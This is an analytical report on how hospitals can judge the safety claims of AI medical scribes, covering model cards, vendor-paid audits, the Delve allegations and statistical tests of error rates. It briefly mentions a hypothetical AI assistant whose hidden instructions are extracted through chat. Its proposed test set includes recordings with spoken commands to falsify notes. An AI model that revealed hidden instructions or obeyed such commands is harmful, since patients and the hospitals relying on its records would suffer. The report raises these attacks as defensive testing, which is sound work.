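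The guidance calls CHAI's Applied Model Card "a great way to collect this information" about a product's risks and biases. One way to judge the card is to compare it with the disclosure list from the Health AI Partnership, a group coordinated from Duke University's health innovation institute. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes the five areas the list covers.

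| What the Health AI Partnership wants disclosed | What CHAI's card has | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and intended use | Uses, users, patients and unsuitable settings | Prose |
| Performance | Results for usefulness, fairness and safety | Numbers, on measures the vendor selects |
| Biases and risks | Known biases, risks and limitations | Prose |
| Regulatory standing | Regulatory approval | Only "if applicable" |
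| Data security | Security practices and accreditations | Only "if applicable" |
| Secondary use and retention of data | No field | None |
| Technical needs, timetable and total cost | Links to other systems, but no field for timetable or cost | Prose |
| The vendor's duties after installation | How the vendor monitors and updates the product, but no field for what it owes the customer | Prose |

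The card also has fields for clinical trials and other evaluations, but vendors need to fill them in only "if available". CHAI's separate checklist for responsible AI requires even less evidence. CHAI (2025) describes it as a self-review tool, and it relies on yes/no questions.

The gaps in the card benefit vendors, because a hospital that knows the full cost of a product, or that the vendor plans to reuse its patients' data, can bargain harder or refuse to buy. But CHAI designed the card to satisfy the federal model card rule, which didn't cover those subjects either. Mark Sendak, who helped develop the Health AI Partnership's list, says model cards are useful to clinicians but do not contain enough information for procurement. CHAI has claimed more for the card. Orr-Ewing's slides say that CHAI worked with vendors and customers to define "the essential data needed for AI model procurement".

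The partnership also has commercial ties. Sendak now runs Vega Health, a marketplace for health care AI, though CAP Today reports that he doesn't charge developers for listings. Duke and Mayo Clinic helped found both the partnership and CHAI, so the differences between the two documents can't simply reflect a split between hospitals' and vendors' interests.

CHAI's card requires figures for each product, even though more than half of the outside contributors came from vendors. This is evidence against the prediction that vendors will resist publishing results. The card's weakness is that each vendor chooses its own measures, as the sample card in CHAI's documentation shows.

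The sample describes software from Aidoc, a company that helped lead the card's design. The software looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and alerts a specialist. It was tested on 220 scans from five US sites, and a hospital can use results like these. The software caught 96 percent of the bleeds and correctly cleared 95 percent of the other scans. These percentages imply that 104 of the scans showed bleeding and that the software missed 4 of them.

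The fairness results are less informative. Aidoc found no statistically significant differences by age, sex or location, and disclosed that it had no data on patients' race. Yet the card lists "None" under "known biases". This may be literally true, since Aidoc had no data to measure racial bias, but a hurried buyer could easily take it as reassurance. The test also included only 104 patients with bleeds. If half of them were women, and the software really caught 98 percent of bleeds in men and 92 percent in women, a test of this size would probably not have revealed the difference.

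Under "Safety and Reliability" on the card, Aidoc reported how quickly its software sends an alert, which took 33.5 seconds on average, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. Speed matters when a patient is bleeding into the brain, but the average covers only the bleeds that the software correctly flagged, so it excludes the four it missed. The card describes the risk of a missed bleed as extra time for the radiologist and doesn't mention harm to the patient. However, a radiologist still reads every scan, and the share of bleeds that the software caught appears elsewhere on the card.

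CHAI published the sample as an illustration still under review and said it was not endorsing the product. It now offers the sample to other vendors as a completed example on its *Applied Model Card* page. A scribe company that followed it could report under "safety" how quickly its notes appear and leave out how often they contain a dangerous error.

Vendors also decide what to keep secret. Aidoc withheld the names of the institutions that supplied its data and the exact size of its training sets as proprietary. Orr-Ewing writes in a set of slides that vendors should share as much as they can "without compromising IP", an exception broad enough to let a vendor withhold unwelcome details.

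CHAI's card still improves on the federal one because CHAI publishes completed cards in an open registry, whereas EHR vendors had to show theirs only to a limited group of users. A rival or a researcher can read Aidoc's card and see that it lacks data on race. CHAI also recommends that developers issue a new card when a product's uses change or a new risk appears. In CHAI's *Health AI Nutrition Label Advances*, an Aidoc executive says the card helps vendors build trust with hospitals and cut duplicated work in procurement, which gives them a commercial reason to fill it in.

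CHAI could fix the card's main weakness by choosing the measures itself. For an AI scribe, it could require the card to include the number of serious errors per 100 notes, with a fixed definition of "serious" and a minimum sample checked against recordings. CHAI already lists AI scribes as a working group topic, and that group could write the definition.

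## Certificates that vendors pay for

Vendors fill in their own model cards, even when someone else designed the form, so hospitals that want an independent assessment usually ask for a certificate. Companies that sell AI to hospitals commonly hold SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, HITRUST or ISO/IEC 42001. In all four schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it.

### What the four certificates examine

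SOC 2 is technically a report, not a certificate. Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, such as encrypting recordings or removing former employees' access. The accountant tests those controls and writes the conclusions. A Type I report covers how the vendor designed its controls as of one date. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

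Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether the system processes data completely and correctly, but the vendor specifies what counts as correct, so it is a weaker test of accuracy than its name suggests. Many vendors leave this category out of their reports.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | What a scribe buyer still doesn't know |
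|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the vendor's listed controls exist and, in Type II, worked | How often notes are wrong |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company identifies and manages risks to its information | How often notes are wrong, or how the company governs its AI |
| HITRUST | Security and privacy controls from a fixed catalogue, from 44 requirements at the lowest level to several hundred at the highest | How often notes are wrong |
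| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company sets AI policies, assesses impacts, tests its systems and corrects faults | Whether the test results were any good |

HITRUST is the strictest of the three security schemes in that its own staff review the assessor's work before issuing the certificate, though the vendor still picks the assessor. HITRUST reported that 99.41 percent of the environments it had certified had no breach in 2024, but it compiled the figure itself and gave no rate for similar companies without its certificate. Companies that pay for a demanding security assessment were probably more careful to begin with.

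ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of the four written for AI. It requires a company to consider how its system could affect people and to document how it will test the system. But the company writes the test criteria, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product.

Suppose a scribe company holds all four certificates, and its product leaves one in ten drug allergies out of its notes. The SOC 2 accountant picks 25 former employees and confirms that each lost access to patients' recordings on their last day. The ISO/IEC 27001 auditor reads the register of security risks and finds it up to date. The HITRUST assessor checks the encryption. For ISO/IEC 42001, the company shows that it set a target of 90 percent of physicians rating the notes as good, surveyed them, and recorded a result of 93 percent. The certificates are all genuine and the assessors did honest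 work, but no assessor checked how often the notes leave out allergies.

Unlike the security standards, ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor grounds to ask why a company that lists "missing clinical information" among its risks measures only satisfaction. A good auditor might ask, but a hospital can't tell from the certificate whether the auditor did.

Security certificates can also miss faults specific to AI. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant whose vendor supplies all the required certificates. Weeks later in the scenario, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions just by chatting with it.

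### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

To test whether a certificate separates good sellers from bad, researchers need an independent measure of quality for sellers with and without it. No published study appears to have made that comparison for AI products. Ontario could make a small one because it has both the security documents and the note errors of the same 20 scribe vendors.

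*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) made the comparison for websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed themselves. The paper matched TRUSTe's membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

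Of roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had TRUSTe's seal. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of those (5.4 percent) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. A rational visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Sites with the seal also tended to be more complicated, which gave them more ways to fail an automated test. To account for this, Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

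TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a bad site may make the changes and keep sending junk mail. TRUSTe had a better defence in the mismatch between its rules and SiteAdvisor's tests, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. Edelman answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A hospital makes the same mistake when it takes a SOC 2 report as evidence that a scribe is safe for patients.

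TRUSTe's enforcement was also weak. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and evaluated them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate, though with so few sites the difference could be luck. Sellers evidently preferred the easier seal, since BBBOnLine closed its privacy scheme to new applicants after few sites joined. BBBOnLine was also slow to process applications.

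### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Edelman showed that a lax certifier attracts bad applicants, but he could not show how the same certifier would behave if someone else were paying. The best evidence on that question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no auditor could inspect the same plant more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while measuring a typical textile plant properly would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing the readings.

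Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly chose about half for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
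- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Bad incentives therefore explain much of the problem, and replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved it.

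The plants responded too, cutting their emissions by 28 percent. The dirtiest plants cut the most, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four features as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the features depend on one another. Without checks, an assigned auditor can collect the fee and invent the numbers. Even with checks, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

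The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, because a scribe vendor can choose a lenient assessor just as a textile mill could, but two conditions may not carry over. First, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, while no US agency can do anything similar to a company whose scribe notes are inaccurate. Second, another engineer could measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. A second reviewer could likewise check scribe notes against the same recordings and count the missing allergies, but would have nothing comparable to measure in an AI policy. Rechecking would therefore improve a certificate for accuracy much more than a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

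### New York's bias audits

New York City has required audits of commercial AI for longer than anywhere else. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't hold a financial stake in the vendor or have helped build the tool, but the employer or vendor may choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

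The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the most-selected group's rate

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city sets no pass mark. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1.

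Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

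Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose tool scored 0.6 could stop using it or decide that it fell outside the law, and would then have nothing to publish. Employers can also have several innocent reasons for not publishing, so readers can't tell which of them had bad results.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law did not clearly define its main terms, leaving auditors, vendors and employers to settle what it meant in practice.

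The city barely enforced it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer has used it, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

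The UK government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, and acknowledged in its September 2025 roadmap for the industry that buyers had trouble judging the quality of these services. The international standards bodies addressed part of the problem in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard may produce more competent auditors, but they will still examine the vendor's management system, and the vendor will still hire them.

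### The allegations against Delve

In New York, the doubts were about audits that nobody could find. In March 2026, a writer alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports had been issued without a real audit.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other assessments. Its founders first worked on an AI medical scribe, then switched to compliance after struggling with health privacy rules themselves. The company reached a valuation of $300 million by promising to cut months of paperwork to days. Many of its customers were AI companies, and some handled patients' data.

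On 19 March, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a Delve customer published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long investigation alleging that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms signed them without checking. If this is true, the reports broke the most basic rule of SOC 2, which is that whoever helps a company set up its controls may not also judge them.

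The evidence came from hundreds of draft reports, reached through a spreadsheet that anyone with the link could open. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same oddly worded sentence in 493 of them. Some commentators turned this into a claim that 493 reports were almost identical, which *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeated. A shared sentence proves only that the reports shared a template, and templates are normal in this business.

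The auditors' findings are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II and covered about three months each. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had not had a security incident, lost a customer or changed anyone in an important role. Even if 99 percent of companies went three months without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7 percent (0.99²⁵⁹), and start-ups change staff more often than that. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system.

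These were drafts, so an auditor could have done the work later and rewritten them. DeepDelver compared a few with the published versions and reported that the text was the same apart from a signature, but that is too few to establish what happened in hundreds of audits.

Delve denies wrongdoing. Before the article appeared, its chief executive told customers that the accusations were "falsified claims" and that their reports remained valid. But in the same email, which DeepDelver reproduced, he confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. The company later attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. It also said "We have never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors make the final decision (quoted in Infinity Compliance, 2026). That is consistent with the allegation that Delve wrote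 the conclusions and others signed them. In April the founders called the affair a "coordinated smear campaign" based partly on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve offered customers free new audits.

DeepDelver is anonymous, so no one can check the author's motives. But DeepDelver published the files and admitted embarrassing conduct by their own company, which had knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies and used Delve's automated answers to reassure customers.

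Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and several customers announced they were moving to rivals. Neither step proves fraud, and in late May Chio, whose own company sells tools for assessing vendors, still described the allegations as unproven. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on them publicly since.

The accounting profession has acted on the general problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms in the main US quality programme have another firm review their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA, which is the accountants' professional body and wrote the SOC 2 standards, warned these reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. This makes sense, because a copied report can look legitimate unless a reviewer compares it with another.

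Peer reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, may now compare about five reports from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments or tests are identical, reviewers could conclude that the audits broke professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The AICPA planned to begin contacting review teams on 1 June. Such comparisons should make mass copying riskier, but a hospital could rely on a bad report for up to three years before a review caught it, and accountants would still be reviewing the work of others in their profession.

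The prices DeepDelver reported are similar to those in Gujarat. Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 when DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor, and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test. When DeepDelver approached one of the audit firms directly, a director allegedly offered both audits for less than $2,000. A hospital can't easily find out what a vendor paid, but it can ask how long the auditor spent and which tests the auditor designed for that vendor.

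DeepDelver wrote that quite a few large buyers accepted the report without reading it, but others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not produce them.

### Insurance and licensed verifiers

An insurer that must pay for a product's failures has a reason to find out how often the product fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, built its business on this idea. It sells insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and wrote a standard for them, AIUC-1. Unlike the four older certificates, AIUC-1 calls for outside tests of the product, including tests for hallucinations, and vendors must repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice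 agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate.

The weakness is that an insurer cares about claims, not harm itself. It would press the vendor to fix errors that lead to lawsuits, but could ignore slow, hard-to-trace harm without losing money. The same start-up profits from both the policy and the popularity of its standard, so it has some reason to keep the standard lenient enough to sell.

A policy's wording also determines which failures it covers. Armilla, another start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for AI that performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. Such a policy would help a hospital whose scribe gets worse after an update, but not one whose scribe has missed one allergy in ten since the first day, because that is its expected performance.

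The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three larger insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from certain policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. If ordinary policies stop covering AI, vendors will have more reason to buy specialised cover and submit to the tests it requires, but they might go uninsured instead. No published claims data yet show whether insured AI products cause less harm than uninsured ones.

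Other reformers want the government to license private verifiers, an idea Hadfield and Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed verifier of their choice. Competition would encourage verifiers to invent cheaper and better tests, which a government department might never do. The government could withdraw the licence of any verifier whose clients failed to meet the targets.

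In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. Developers certified by a state-approved body would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass that year. Critics could reasonably object that this protection would weaken liability, which is one of the few reasons vendors have to prevent harm to patients who aren't their customers.

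Licensing also doesn't stop vendors from shopping around for a verifier. Credit-rating agencies were officially recognised when they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later collapsed, and the federal government had authorised the bodies that certified eClinicalWorks. A licence protects buyers only if the licensing authority regularly repeats some of the verifier's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

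### Taking the choice of auditor away from the vendor

Random assignment has the strongest evidence behind it. Gujarat adopted it statewide in 2015. Software picks each plant's auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, so plants still fund their audits but can't use the money to influence them. The new rules also require auditors' work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL's account of the expansion gives no figures for the accuracy of the statewide audits, so the original trial remains the main evidence.

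The cost need not be prohibitive. Suppose each of the roughly 60 scribes on sale gets a proper accuracy test once a year for $100,000, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work for another $20,000. The total would be $7.2 million a year. If vendors passed all of it on to 3,000 hospitals, each hospital would pay $2,400 a year.

Vendors would object that a randomly chosen auditor may not understand their product and would gain access to trade secrets. The first objection is fair, because an accountant who is good at checking passwords may know nothing about clinical notes. A scheme would have to choose from qualified testers, and there are few of them. Confidentiality agreements can address much of the concern about trade secrets. A harder problem is that plants in Gujarat had to take part, whereas a scribe vendor could decline and sell to hospitals that don't require the test. To prevent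 this, a government, a large insurer or a big enough group of hospitals would have to make the test a condition of purchase.

The last option is for buyers to pay the tester themselves. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if the hope of future fees made its ratings more generous.

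Buyer-funded testing is hard to sustain, though. Credit-rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but most switched to charging issuers around 1970, partly because photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating without paying. Similarly, if one hospital pays to test an AI scribe, others can wait and use the result for free.

ECRI, an American nonprofit, shows that the model can work in health care. It has tested medical devices for decades, refuses money from their manufacturers and gets much of its income from hospitals that subscribe. Subscriptions partly solve the free-rider problem because only members get the detailed results. But the small hospitals least able to test a scribe themselves may also be unable to afford a subscription.

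## How a buyer can test a safety claim

A hospital that can't get an independent assessment can still test a vendor's figure itself, in five steps. The example used here is Scribe X, an invented product that its vendor advertises as "99% accurate, fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 notes". The severe error rate is similar to the rate of severe hallucinations that Pieces advertised to Texas hospitals, but everything else about Scribe X is made up.

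### Step 1: Rewrite the claim so that it could be false

A vendor's claim of "99 percent accurate" could refer to words, facts or whole notes, and the figure can change greatly depending on which is counted. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 31 of 44 draft notes from two commercial scribes, with an average of 2.9 errors per note. If the notes averaged 300 words and each error affected one word, a vendor could call the drafts 99 percent accurate by word, even though only about 30 percent of the notes were free of errors.

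"Severe" is just as flexible. Taylor and colleagues recorded 23 ratings of 4 or 5 across 356 drafts on the Davis physicians' 0-to-5 scale of danger, but only 7 were 5s. A vendor that counted only the 5s would cut its reported severe error rate by 70 percent without improving any notes. That count would exclude a false statement that a patient had diabetes, which scored 4.

The hospital should therefore decide what each part of the claim means before it speaks to the vendor.

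| Part of the claim | Open question | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Words, facts or notes? | The note has no error that a doctor would need to correct |
| Severe error | How bad, and who judges? | Doctors agree that it could delay a diagnosis, change treatment or kill |
| Denominator | Drafts or signed notes? | All drafts, before a clinician corrects them |
| Population | Which visits? | Adult primary care, including visits with accents and interpreters |
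| Version | Which product? | Version 4.2, with the language model it uses today |
| Comparison | Better than what? | Notes that the same clinicians write without a scribe |
| Who counted | The vendor, users or outsiders? | Reviewers with the recording, whom the vendor does not pay |

The denominator matters most for Scribe X. At Davis, 5.3 percent of drafts contained an error that physicians thought could cause serious harm. For that rate to fall to 1 in 100,000 signed notes, physicians would have to catch about 99.98 percent of those errors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, points out that published studies don't show whether clinicians catch errors at all.

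The comparison matters because doctors' own notes contain mistakes too. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five staged visits, and 30 blinded raters scored them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine. The gap was widest for a visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and scribes averaged 20.3, according to Epocrates. The clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day, and the raters scored general quality, not danger. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a scribe's notes will be at least as good as the notes they replace.

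The rewritten claim reads: "At least 99 percent of version 4.2's drafts of adult primary care visits contain no error that a doctor would need to correct, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain a severe error, as judged by independent reviewers with access to the recordings." If the vendor says it meant something else, the hospital has already learned something useful. If the product were an alert system instead of a scribe, the hospital would also want to know the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) at its own rate of disease.

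### Step 2: Ask for the evidence behind the number

The Health AI Partnership's published disclosure framework can help a buyer test a safety claim. It is free, and a hospital can adapt it. Healthcare Innovation reports that the framework came from people at institutions that were already drafting their own assessments because vendors didn't tell them enough to make a purchase.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is longer, with 94 questions for vendors, and the council advises small and rural organisations to begin with a baseline set. Despite its length, the guide has no question directly about how many outputs contain a dangerous error. The closest questions are about validation methods and performance metrics, which Scribe X's vendor could answer by giving its word-level accuracy.

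For Scribe X, the hospital should add a few requests of its own:

- The number of notes that reviewers checked and the number of severe errors they found, as counts rather than percentages.
- Every test of the current version, including any that the vendor abandoned or never published.
- The reviewers' instructions, and who paid them.
- Separate results by specialty, language and accent.
- Every change to the underlying model since the test.

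Counts are especially useful because they can show what the vendor measured. Suppose the vendor answers that customers have reported 40 severe errors in 5 million notes. That is 0.8 per 100,000, which is consistent with the advertised figure, but it includes only the errors customers reported. If clinicians notice and report only one severe error in a thousand, the real rate is 1 in 125 notes.

The council's minimum evidence for any AI product includes test plans and results, performance baselines and a version history. A young company may have little of this for legitimate reasons, but a company that advertises a precise error rate should be able to produce the test it came from. If it can't, the hospital should ignore the number.

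### Step 3: Check the sample size

Suppose the vendor does produce a test, in which reviewers checked n notes and found no severe errors. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have turned up. If the true rate is p, and errors in different notes are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit to be the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

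(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and noted that it works when n is above 30. A surgeon with 100 perfect operations can claim a complication rate below 3 percent, but not a rate of zero.

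To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes contain a severe error, Scribe X's vendor would need to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. If reviewers spent 15 minutes listening to each visit, that would take 75,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. A vendor could check the notes faster with another AI system, but it would then have to show how many severe errors that system misses.

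A hospital that checks 500 of its own notes can't come close to confirming the claim. It can, however, refute it.

| Severe errors in 500 notes | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least this many if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | Certain |
| 1 | 0.95%, or 1 in 105 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1.3%, or 1 in 79 | 1 in 80,000 |

Even if the hospital finds no errors, the true rate could still be 600 times the advertised one. But a single severe error should make the hospital very doubtful of the claim, and two would practically rule it out. An even smaller sample can expose a bad product. If Scribe X made serious errors as often as the scribe at Davis, 60 notes would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

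The "99% accurate" half of the claim is much easier to test. If it is true, about 5 of the 500 drafts should need correcting, and the chance of finding 10 or more is about 3 percent.

These calculations assume that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only 80 percent, finding none in 500 notes supports an upper limit of 0.75 percent on the severe error rate, instead of 0.6 percent. The sample should also include many doctors, with ten notes from each of 50 rather than 50 from each of ten, because one doctor's accent or faulty microphone can affect all of that doctor's notes. Small groups of patients need extra notes. If reviewers find no severe errors in 50 visits with an interpreter, the rate for those patients could still be as high as 6 percent.

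### Step 4: Run a live test, then a silent trial

A live test is cheap enough to run on several products. Biro's team edited 11 real visits into scripts. For each product, two medical residents took turns reading the doctor's part while a researcher read the patient's, with the scribe running. The two products made almost the same number of errors per note, but omissions accounted for 83 percent of errors in one and 54 percent in the other. A hospital might reasonably prefer the product with fewer omissions, since doctors find omissions harder to notice than wrong statements.

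Even a small test can reveal large differences between products. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played the same eight consultations, less than an hour of audio, to seven scribes. The typical number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for the best products to six for the worst. Four doctors then rated how serious each error was. A hallucination was more than three times as likely as an omission to be serious, but omissions were so common that they made up 60 percent of the serious errors. At Davis, hallucinations had produced slightly more serious errors than omissions had, so a hospital should count both.

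The choice of scripts can decide the result. In the same study, the scribes made a median of five errors on a consultation about a rash and none on one about headaches. The doctor in the headache case had a clear diagnosis and plan, while the rash case ended in uncertainty and further tests. A vendor that demonstrates its product on the headache script will look much better than one given the rash script, so the hospital should write the scripts and keep them secret until the test.

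Scripts can also contain deliberate traps. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers planted 20 interpreter errors in five Spanish and English conversations and counted how many appeared in the notes. A hospital can add its own traps, such as a patient who corrects a dose mid-sentence or a relative who describes someone else's allergy.

Scribe X should go on to a silent trial only if it does well in the live test. In a silent trial, such as Mass General Brigham's test of its sepsis alert, the product runs on real visits but has no effect on care. With a scribe, patients must first agree to the recording. The clinician writes the note as usual without seeing the scribe's draft, and reviewers later compare the draft with the recording. Before the trial starts, the hospital should agree with the vendor that it will keep the recordings until the reviewers have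 finished.

Listening to 500 fifteen-minute visits takes 125 hours. If a second reviewer repeats a fifth of them, the total is 150 hours, or $22,500 at an illustrative $150 an hour, plus the time to compare notes and organise the trial. The Davis physicians' ratings of their own drafts took much less time, a median of 38 seconds each to enter, though most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to rate. Such ratings, made from memory, are better suited to routine monitoring than to deciding whether to buy.

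### Setting the pass marks first

The hospital should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, staff who like the product will be tempted to decide that its score was good enough. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, if possible, different people introduce an AI tool and oversee it. By the same logic, the doctors championing Scribe X shouldn't choose its pass marks.

Each criterion needs its own minimum score, so that a high security score can't make up for dangerous notes, as it could in Ontario. The marks below are only examples.

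| Meaning of "safe" | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate output | 500 drafts from the silent trial | At most 9 need correcting |
| No harm to patients | The same 500 drafts | At most 1 has a severe error |
| Equal performance across groups | 20 scripts, each read in two accents | No severe errors in either accent, and at most 2 more faulty notes in one than the other |
| Data security | Outside penetration test of the current version | No serious weakness left unrepaired |
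| Legal compliance | Consent records for all 500 visits | No recording without consent |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | 20 recordings that include a spoken command to falsify the note | The scribe obeys none |

The last row covers attacks by spoken command. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists these among the risks of AI scribes, and a patient seeking drugs might try one.

If a buyer allows at most one severe error in 500 drafts, a scribe with a true severe-error rate of 1 percent has only a 4 percent chance of passing. A better scribe, with a rate of 1 in 500, would still fail about a quarter of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake, but reviewers would have to listen to more visits.

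The accuracy mark tests whether the vendor's claim is true, not whether the product is good enough to buy. About a third of the Davis drafts had some fault, so a similar scribe would fall far short of this mark but might still be useful. A hospital can set a lower mark for buying, as long as it does so in advance and doesn't then treat the advertised 99 percent as true. If every product fails, the hospital can wait, or use a scribe only for visits where mistakes would do little harm.

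The hospital should also test how well its doctors catch errors, because its plan for safe use depends on their catching them. It could plant 40 errors in draft notes from the scripted visits and count how many the doctors correct. If they miss ten, a rule that doctors must review every note offers much less protection than it seems to.

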